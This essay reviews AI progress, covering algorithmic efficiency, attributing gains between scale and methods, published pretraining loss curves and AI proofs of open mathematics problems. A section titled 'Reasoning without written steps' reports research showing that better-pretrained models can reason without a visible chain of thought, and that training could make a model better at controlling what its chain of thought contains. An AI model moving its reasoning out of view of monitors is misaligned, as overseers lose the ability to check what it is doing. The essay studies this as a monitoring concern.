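Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat now matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a plausible split of this saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for data. These are guesses by someone who says he has never trained a language model, but they show how a 600-fold saving could include only a fivefold improvement in algorithms if tuning and data are counted separately. Some of the disagreement is also about the period covered. One of the researchers behind the LSTM experiments replied that newer techniques, including reinforcement learning, fell outside their study, which stopped in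 mid-2023.

Anson Ho, the first author of both of Epoch's studies, is similarly cautious in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Published estimates of the yearly gain, including their error bars, run from 1.1 to 300 times. Some simple methods give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also doubts that gains from scale explain everything, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Like Millidge, Ho thinks better data played a large part.

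Ho says the biggest gap is in post-training. Estimating a trend requires knowing how much compute each model used, and developers publish very little about this stage. The few available figures are hard to combine. A 2023 analysis estimated that most individual post-training techniques were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute, Epoch estimated about tenfold for early reasoning models, and Anthropic once gave an informal rate of threefold a year without explaining it.

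More disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is left out when their gains are measured in training compute. Studies that use loss miss these gains entirely because they cover only pretraining, where algorithmic progress is measured best but matters least for explaining reasoning models.

### Dividing credit between causes that interact

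Even with perfect data, researchers would still have to decide how to divide the credit between scale and new methods. Suppose that greater scale alone raises a test score by 2 points and a new method alone raises it by 1, but the two together raise it by 10. If the developer scales up first, scale adds 2 points and the method adds 8, but if the developer adopts the method first, the method adds 1 point and scale adds 9.

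| | Credit to scale | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Scale added first | 2 | 8 |
| Method added first | 9 | 1 |
| Shapley average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The Shapley average, which comes from game theory, is the mean of what a cause adds across every possible order of adding the causes. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to choose an order. But 7 of the 10 points appear only when scale and the method are combined, and the average splits those 7 points equally, giving scale 5.5 points in total and the method 4.5. It would give the same shares if scale alone added 5.5 points, the method alone added 4.5, and there was no interaction. Giving up the method would lose the developer 8 points in the original case, but 4.5 in the case without interaction.

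Chain-of-thought prompting is a real example. On GSM8K, moving from the smallest PaLM model to the largest raised accuracy by 13 points when the prompt contained answer-only examples. Switching the smallest model to worked examples lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but making both changes raised it by 52. The prompt's contribution is therefore −0.8 points if it is counted before scale and 39 points if it is counted after. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 19.1 points, which doesn't show that the prompt helped only the larger models.

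Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use Shapley averages to estimate how much of the improvement in loss between two models came from algorithms. The share depends on which models they compare. It is 41% between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but 5% between an early Transformer and GPT-2, when developers were scaling up quickly. Mertens and colleagues use Shapley averages to explain differences among all 809 models, and attribute 32% of the variation to compute and 14% to the company. Nearly half remains unexplained. These percentages depend on the set of models studied, and compute would tend to get a larger share in a set with a wider range of compute.

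Measuring progress in effective compute avoids the problem only when a new method gives the same gain at every scale. The factors then multiply, so their logarithms add and the order doesn't matter. With the two loss curves from earlier, the gain varies with scale, so the order does matter. Moving from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations under the old method raises effective compute by 4 powers of ten. Adopting the new method at 10²⁰ operations adds nothing, but making both changes adds 4.8 powers of ten. The method therefore gets credit for 0.8 powers of ten if it is counted after the increase in operations, and for none if it is counted before.

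Asking how much would be lost by removing one cause and keeping everything else gives a clearer answer. In the invented case, removing scale loses 9 points and removing the method loses 8. These add up to 17 points out of 10 because the 7 points that need both causes are counted in both losses. A reader of Byrnes's post made the same point about reinforcement learning and its training problems. Neither works without the other, so the question of which caused more of the progress has no good answer.

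## Reasoning gains with and without better base models

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 come close to separating the effect of better base models from that of other improvements. Pretraining loss describes a base model before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's changed little between 2023 and the end of 2025, the years in which reasoning models appeared, and then fell steeply in 2026. The gains made in the flat years therefore give an idea of how much developers achieved without better base models, and those made in 2026 give an idea of what better ones might add.

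This is a natural experiment in which both companies changed many other things at the same time, so the comparison is much cruder than the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues.

### From loss to probability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress text. If so, a model's loss should closely track its ability.

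A loss of L corresponds to a typical next-token probability of e^−L.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 0.47 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.48 |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low probabilities than the ordinary average is. If a model gives two actual tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.18, the geometric mean is 0.40 and the ordinary average is 0.54.

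The small gain from 0.40 to 0.47 compounds over a passage. For a typical stretch of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it (e^(100 × 0.15)). These figures apply only to the test set, which OpenAI took from its own code.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's loss curve, which falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1's figure therefore doesn't mean that it predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

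The loss also does not measure whatever a model gains by thinking before it answers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan showed the losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 transcribed the charts' values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). "Claude 3.6" is the common name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

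| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons within a company are more reliable than comparisons between the two companies.

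The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. By comparison, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a 0.002 fall in loss would account for less than one of the 22 points.

Claude's scores rose by 10.5 points over eight months with no measurable change in loss. Of those points, 7.6 came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had optional extended thinking. The other 2.9 came from an ordinary update, so developers were also improving post-training in ways that had little to do with long chains of thought.

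GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. In early 2025, reasoning training therefore gave a larger gain than a better base model, at least on the tasks in this index. Better pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o. No model in the table combines GPT-4.5's pretraining loss with o3's reasoning training, but such a model would score 159 if the two gains simply added up. It might do better than that, because in the chess results, models with lower pretraining loss also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

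Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A base model that predicts text well will be good at something, but later training may still make a less accurate one very capable.

OpenAI's flat period lasted much longer than the seven months between o1 and o3. Mowshowitz reads the published curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5.2 at 152.0 on Epoch's index, about 26 points above GPT-4's 126.2. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

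That is mostly right, but pretraining can improve without lowering the loss. A developer with a more efficient method can use it to lower the loss, or to build a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss. A cheaper model also reduces the cost of reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, since both require generating huge numbers of tokens. OpenAI's curve would not show any of this. The existing base models also mattered, since o1 started from a level of pretraining that had taken years to reach.

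So the equal-loss comparisons are strong evidence against the explanation that reasoning models did better because their base models had become better predictors. But between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI added reinforcement learning, much longer answers and the use of tools within the chain of thought, and the comparisons can't show how much each contributed.

### A wider test on open models

The tables cover seven models chosen by a company that was arguing for a position. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss, and Kaplan was explaining why such limits would miss much of the progress. Ivanov tested the same point more systematically in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download.

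Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. This gave 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than anything the models had trained on, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. A simple formula then predicted the scores:

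ECI = constant − b × (loss of the base model) + 6.9 × (years since the start)

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Its last term means that a model released a year after another with an equally good base model should score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the yearly gain without a better base model was 52% as large (interval 35% to 75%). Over the 18 months in the sample, the best score rose by about 20 points, and a model with an unchanged loss would have gained about 10.

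The 6.9 points include anything that improved with time and did not show up in the loss, so they don't show that post-training deserves about half the credit and pretraining the other half. They cover better reinforcement learning, longer answers and distillation from stronger closed models. They may also include some pretraining, because a developer who adds synthetic chains of thought to the pretraining data could make the base model much better at reasoning while barely changing its loss on ordinary text. The 13.3 points also follow only the best models, whereas the formula covers models of all sizes.

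All 19 were already reasoning models, so the result excludes the original 15.5-point jump from GPT-4o to o1 and measures only how fast the approach improved afterwards. That makes the 52% more impressive, because the easiest gains had already been made.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. One comparison suggests that they can improve faster. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had an AECI of 169.9 and a loss of 0.250. Fable 5.1, released in August, had an AECI of 174.6 and a loss of 0.248. The AECI rose by nearly five points in two months, whereas at Ivanov's rate it would rise by a little over one point at a fixed loss.

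### The steep fall of 2026

By then, better base models were arriving too. From February 2026, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than before, at a rate of 0.156 a year. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out when they calculated that rate, so the model offers a small check on it. The model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would take about ten weeks at the new rate. This shows no sign of a slowdown, although an internal model appears on the chart earlier in its life than a released one does.

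Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3, the first model after the long flat stretch to show a clear improvement.

Pachocki connects the fall in loss to gains in mathematics. According to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a report from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in the company's Slack threads. Pachocki also associates losses below 0.8 with major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

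The timing is suggestive and the arithmetic of dependent steps offers a plausible mechanism, but there is little evidence beyond the timing. The model at 0.76 had also been trained with reinforcement learning and could think for a long time, and OpenAI has not described trying the same problems on an older base model given that training. Nobody picked out 0.76 in advance, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of AI, objecting that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

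Anthropic's figures for 2026 show the two kinds of progress mixed together.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

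Lower loss generally goes with a higher score here, which was not true of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. But the unreleased August model scored 1.6 points lower on the index than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss, and 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 despite having a loss within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's. Perhaps Anthropic had not finished post-training the model by August, or had improved the training by September.

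### Whether the curve can be trusted

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

The criticism, as Ivanov describes it, is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have been training recent models with more emphasis on code. A model that improved only at predicting code would still lower the curve. Training on code similar to OpenAI's would also lower it, even if the training data excluded the test files.

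Ivanov's data partly answer the question. The study measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using three datasets for each. The three measures rose and fell together across the open models, and the 52% hardly changed when Ivanov switched between them. Among open models, at least, a low loss on code is therefore not just a sign of specialisation. But Ivanov did not test the OpenAI models released since February, which are the ones in question.

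Anthropic's curve is better evidence because it comes from a different company and different data. Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.03 to 0.04 a year, depending on whether the calculation ends with Fable 5.2 or the unreleased November model. Pretraining at Anthropic seems to have sped up too, but by a factor of one and a half to two rather than seven. Some of the difference may be real, since OpenAI had more ground to make up after its flat years, and some may come from the test set.

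Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not produce a bend in 2026, and it does not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

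Training details can also change the loss. Kaplan points out that developers can change how they lower the learning rate at the end of a run, or add other training goals, and get a worse loss but an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Both are discussing how a company could get around a limit on loss, but ordinary changes in training could unintentionally distort a curve in the same way.

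Puzzlingly, the steep fall in loss had little effect on the rate of progress on benchmarks. METR's researchers estimate that the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up by 4 to 10 times, 机器之心 reports, but the ECI showed no matching change. They take this as a sign that a given fall in loss does not reliably produce the same gain in capability. Scores on Anthropic's index suggest the same. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 points a year, while the loss did not change. It then rose by 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 points a year, while the loss fell by 0.141.

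If OpenAI's curve is accurate, the most likely reason is that the gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking. Introducing reasoning training had produced one large jump, and Ord had predicted that each later gain would need far more compute. Better pretraining may then have kept progress from slowing. The fall may also exaggerate the general improvement because it was largest for code, or a point on the index may be harder to gain at 170 than at 130. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

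Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR estimated in November that the overall capability of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, according to 虎嗅网. The researchers thought that AI help with research was probably an important reason but could not rule out others.

### Reasoning without written steps

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with better pretraining, as measured by lower loss, were better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. They studied this at OpenAI because the company relies partly on reading chains of thought to check what its models are doing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contained.

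It makes sense that models with lower loss are better at unwritten reasoning. A model predicting the next token of a program has no scratchpad, so it must do any calculation the prediction requires inside the network. The loss therefore partly measures how much calculation the network can do without writing it down.

Better pretraining can therefore improve reasoning directly, even in models that do write out their steps. If an argument takes 100 small steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the argument correctly 37% of the time. A better base model might do three small steps at once and write only the result, which leaves about 33 written steps. If each of these is still 99% reliable, the model succeeds 72% of the time. Even at 98%, it would succeed 51% of the time. The chain of thought would also be a third as long, which would save inference compute.

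draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base-model loss and unwritten reasoning. Part of the correlation may come from the design of the network and not from better prediction as such. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, a network that passes each token through the same layers several times. Looping lets a model do more calculations in sequence before it commits to a token, which eases the limit that the scratchpad was meant to get around.

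If the report is right, some of the improvement in OpenAI's base models came from moving reasoning out of the written chain of thought and into the network. A user might see the same answer either way, but credit for it would shift from reinforcement learning and inference compute towards architecture and pretraining.

### What lowered the loss

A lower loss shows that pretraining improved, but not whether the cause was more compute, better data or better methods. Under the 2020 scaling law, loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, so going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute. OpenAI could have used 37 times the compute, made training 37 times more efficient, or improved each about sixfold. The exponent comes from ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code, so 37 is a rough figure.

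Raschka (2026) asks in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* for the same losses to be plotted against training compute instead of time. That chart, which OpenAI has not published, would largely show why the models improved. Compute would explain the improvement if every model fell on one smooth curve, and better data and methods would explain it if the 2026 models fell well below the curve through the older ones. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the training text.

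Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 30 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that many took far less, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss is. A developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

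Anthropic had a reason to publish these figures. Laws in California and New York set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the models they regulate most strictly, and since June Anthropic has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵. The figures support its argument that the current threshold misses capable models. They also fit the evidence from 2024 and 2025, when Claude's scores rose with no change in loss.

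Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of this is not counted in the total for a single training run. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations may depend on thousands of earlier experiments that showed which data and methods to use, and on text that other models used a great deal of compute to generate. Working out how much each factor contributed to the lower losses of 2026 would require knowing how much compute went into those experiments, which neither company's loss curve includes.

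## Mathematics from olympiad medals to open problems

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison of scale and human expertise than loss curves do. Between 2024 and 2026, developers tried specialised and general systems on the same exam and then on open problems. The results also test the best-known argument for relying on compute, Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson".

### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning, as opposed to methods that build researchers' understanding of a subject into the system, such as writing a chess program around the advice of grandmasters.

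The argument assumes that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so much more of it becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes. It also assumes that built-in knowledge helps straight away but adds little as compute grows, while search and learning keep improving. If all this is true, general methods eventually overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge, however far behind they start.

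Suppose a specialised system scores 40% on a test and gains 2 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while a general one scores 10% and gains 12. After three such increases, both score 46%. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes about five years, and the specialised system scores higher until then. A temporary lead is therefore not evidence against Sutton's argument. A specialised system that gained as much from extra compute as the general one would be better evidence.

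### Silver in a formal language

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem requires a proof and is worth seven points. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 points on that year's problems, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, it might start by writing the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Lean would accept this step and return what was left to prove, that 2*m* + 2*n* is even. A language model proposed the steps, and a search method based on AlphaZero explored the promising ones. The model then trained on the completed proofs. Because Lean rejects invalid steps, a proof that reached the right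 conclusion through mistakes that cancelled out received no reward.

Few people write mathematics in Lean, so Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. During the olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it found a solution, which took up to three days.

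AlphaGeometry 2 was more specialised. One part applied fixed rules of plane geometry to work out everything that followed from a diagram. When this was not enough, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw. The system solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

AlphaProof solved three of the other five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. People also had to translate the exam into formal language by hand before the systems could start.

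AlphaProof only partly fits Sutton's contrast. It relied on learning and search, the two methods Sutton recommends, and could use a lot of compute. But it also drew on human knowledge in Lean itself, in the library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians had written for Lean, and in the translated exam. AlphaGeometry 2's fixed rules are closer to the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about.

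### Gold in ordinary prose

A year later, general models did better without a formal language. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

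Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a three-person team that prepared for two months. The team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof tools. The model reported that it could not solve the sixth problem. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them, so OpenAI had evidently found some way around this limitation. OpenAI has not published a technical account of how it judged proofs during training, or disclosed the model's size or compute use.

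Google DeepMind disclosed slightly more. It used reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, and let the model explore several lines of thought in parallel. It also gave the model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and, in the model's instructions, general hints about olympiad problems. Google's general model therefore had some help specific to the exam, though the company did not say how much difference this made.

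Google DeepMind's results come closest to a controlled comparison, because the company had both approaches available and its score rose from 28 to 35 when it entered the general model. But the problems were different, and language models had also improved in other ways in the year between the two attempts. Formal systems were improving too. Later that month, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system, which combined a language model with Lean, had produced formal proofs for five of the six problems. The general models' advantage in 2025 was therefore clearer in speed and convenience than in the score.

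### From exam problems to research

Unlike an olympiad problem, which has a known solution that a talented teenager can find within hours, an open problem may have no short solution. Quanta Magazine calls OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

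In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented the next batch of results, in subjects from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. The tokens used to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

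The Navier–Stokes proof took a much larger effort. The problem asks whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the work. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. It then set its agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

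Those rumours may have helped by suggesting that a large effort was worth making, much as o1's success helped OpenAI's rivals. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year. Buckmaster says that information about their work had reached OpenAI before it sent its first prompt.

OpenAI's agents found the argument first, and another general model then translated it into Lean for checking. AlphaProof, by contrast, had used Lean throughout its search, and the feedback at each step shaped what it tried next.

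### Three proofs from autumn 2026

Three later results differ in how much people guided the work.

| | Unique Games | Aaronson–Ambainis | Cohen–Lenstra (one case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | 6 October | 6 November | 2 December |
| Model | Unreleased OpenAI model | Unreleased Anthropic model in another company's research system | Internal version of Gemini 4 |
| Agents | Probably one | More than one, number not given | A team, size unclear |
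| Running time | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro on average across the release | Complete proof on the third day | Unclear |
| Choice of problem | One of about 4,000 that OpenAI tried | A deliberate target, reasons not given | Unclear |
| Checking | Lean | Lean and human experts | Computer check of the main theorems |

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can do it unless a very large class of seemingly hard problems can also be solved efficiently. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard too.

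OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the model behind the October release was internal, but gives no information about its training. OpenAI says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), and names at least one exception, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The Unique Games proof was probably produced the same way as most of the results, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them.

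In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. They conclude that the average result cannot have involved a swarm of 10,000 agents, as some earlier work had. OpenAI solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about one in 11. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per solved problem was about $1,100 to $11,000.

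When each attempt takes so few resources, choosing the right problem matters much less. A mathematician may spend years on a conjecture, so has to judge beforehand whether it can be solved yet. OpenAI could try thousands of problems and see which ones it solved. Mathematicians had still supplied most of the judgement about which questions were worth answering, because they had posed the problems and made some of them famous.

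The Unique Games proof seems to contain new ideas rather than recombine the experts' own attempts. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it uses a strange recursive construction to introduce a completely new code (a way of adding redundancy to information), instead of either of the codes that specialists had relied on. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, and still thinks that a more natural proof may exist. Human experts were making progress by other routes. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of OpenAI's proof were circulating by 11 September, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

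Lean was especially useful for proofs that nobody had yet understood. Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about formulas that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. It states that if the formula's degree is low and its value varies enough, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on the result, however long the string is. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

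f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in f when the bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02.

The conjecture matters because a formula of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading influential bits one at a time until the rest hardly matter. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Swayne (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that this result concerns how often a computer must read its input, not the total time it needs.

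The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system. After the system found a complete proof, PSI gave it related problems, and it improved the original result twice while working on them. PSI's summary of the run does not include the number of copies or their instructions.

People contributed mainly before and after the run. The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. In August, Guy Blanc and three colleagues had proved the conjecture's prediction for one restricted type of quantum algorithm. They then studied the full proof and wrote an explanation of it, with help from Anthropic's public models (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*).

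The Cohen–Lenstra case involved the most direct human guidance. The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how badly a number system fails to have unique factorisation into primes. It predicts how often each possible group appears, and in the simplest setting, groups with more symmetries are rarer. For example, two groups with nine elements can occur, one with 6 symmetries and the other with 48, so the first should appear eight times as often.

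Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of Google DeepMind agents proved one case of the conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. How much credit the agents deserve depends on what that guidance was. They did most of the mathematics if Pagano only chose the problem and rejected unpromising results, but not if he suggested the key idea.

### How well the bitter lesson holds up

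Results since 2024 have mostly fit Sutton's argument. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems for research mathematics are now usually agents built around general language models, whether they write formal or ordinary proofs. Specialised software used to make up most of the system and is now a layer around a general model.

Learning seems to have contributed more to this progress than search, the other of Sutton's two general methods. AlphaProof spent up to three days on a single exam problem, while the average result in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These times come from different hardware and cannot be compared exactly, but the problems became far harder without a matching rise in thinking time. Much more of the compute had gone into training, and OpenAI's base models had become much better at predicting text by then. Some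 of the search had also moved into the chain of thought.

However, these models learned from centuries of human mathematical writing, whereas AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described language models as a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence for a modest version of the lesson, that knowledge learned from data beats knowledge written in by hand. They provide much less evidence about whether a system could have reached them without learning from human mathematics.

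Critics of Sutton's lesson can also reply that people chose the general methods, built the proof checkers and selected the training problems, and that all of this is human knowledge. These choices did matter. OpenAI's decision to work on reasoning was a human judgement, and Lean would have been of little use without the library that mathematicians spent years writing. But if every design decision counts as built-in knowledge, no method is general and Sutton's claim cannot be tested. The claim is also untestable if its defenders call any method general once it has succeeded.

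A more useful test is how much of a component someone would have to rebuild for a different subject. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought also works for programming and science. Lean is useful throughout mathematics and for verifying software, but is of little use in history. AlphaGeometry 2's rules apply only to geometry, and Google's olympiad hints only to competition problems. The components that are narrowest by this test have lost the most importance since 2024, as Sutton would expect. Knowledge of how to train and check a system has become more important, and Sutton's argument gives no reason to think that compute will replace it.

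Nobody outside PSI knows how much its research system added. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI may have succeeded because of its research system, but it also used a different model and possibly a much longer run. Running the same Anthropic model for three days without PSI's software would help to separate these explanations. Repeating the Cohen–Lenstra work without Pagano would help to show how much human guidance contributed, provided that the agents had no access to the finished proof.

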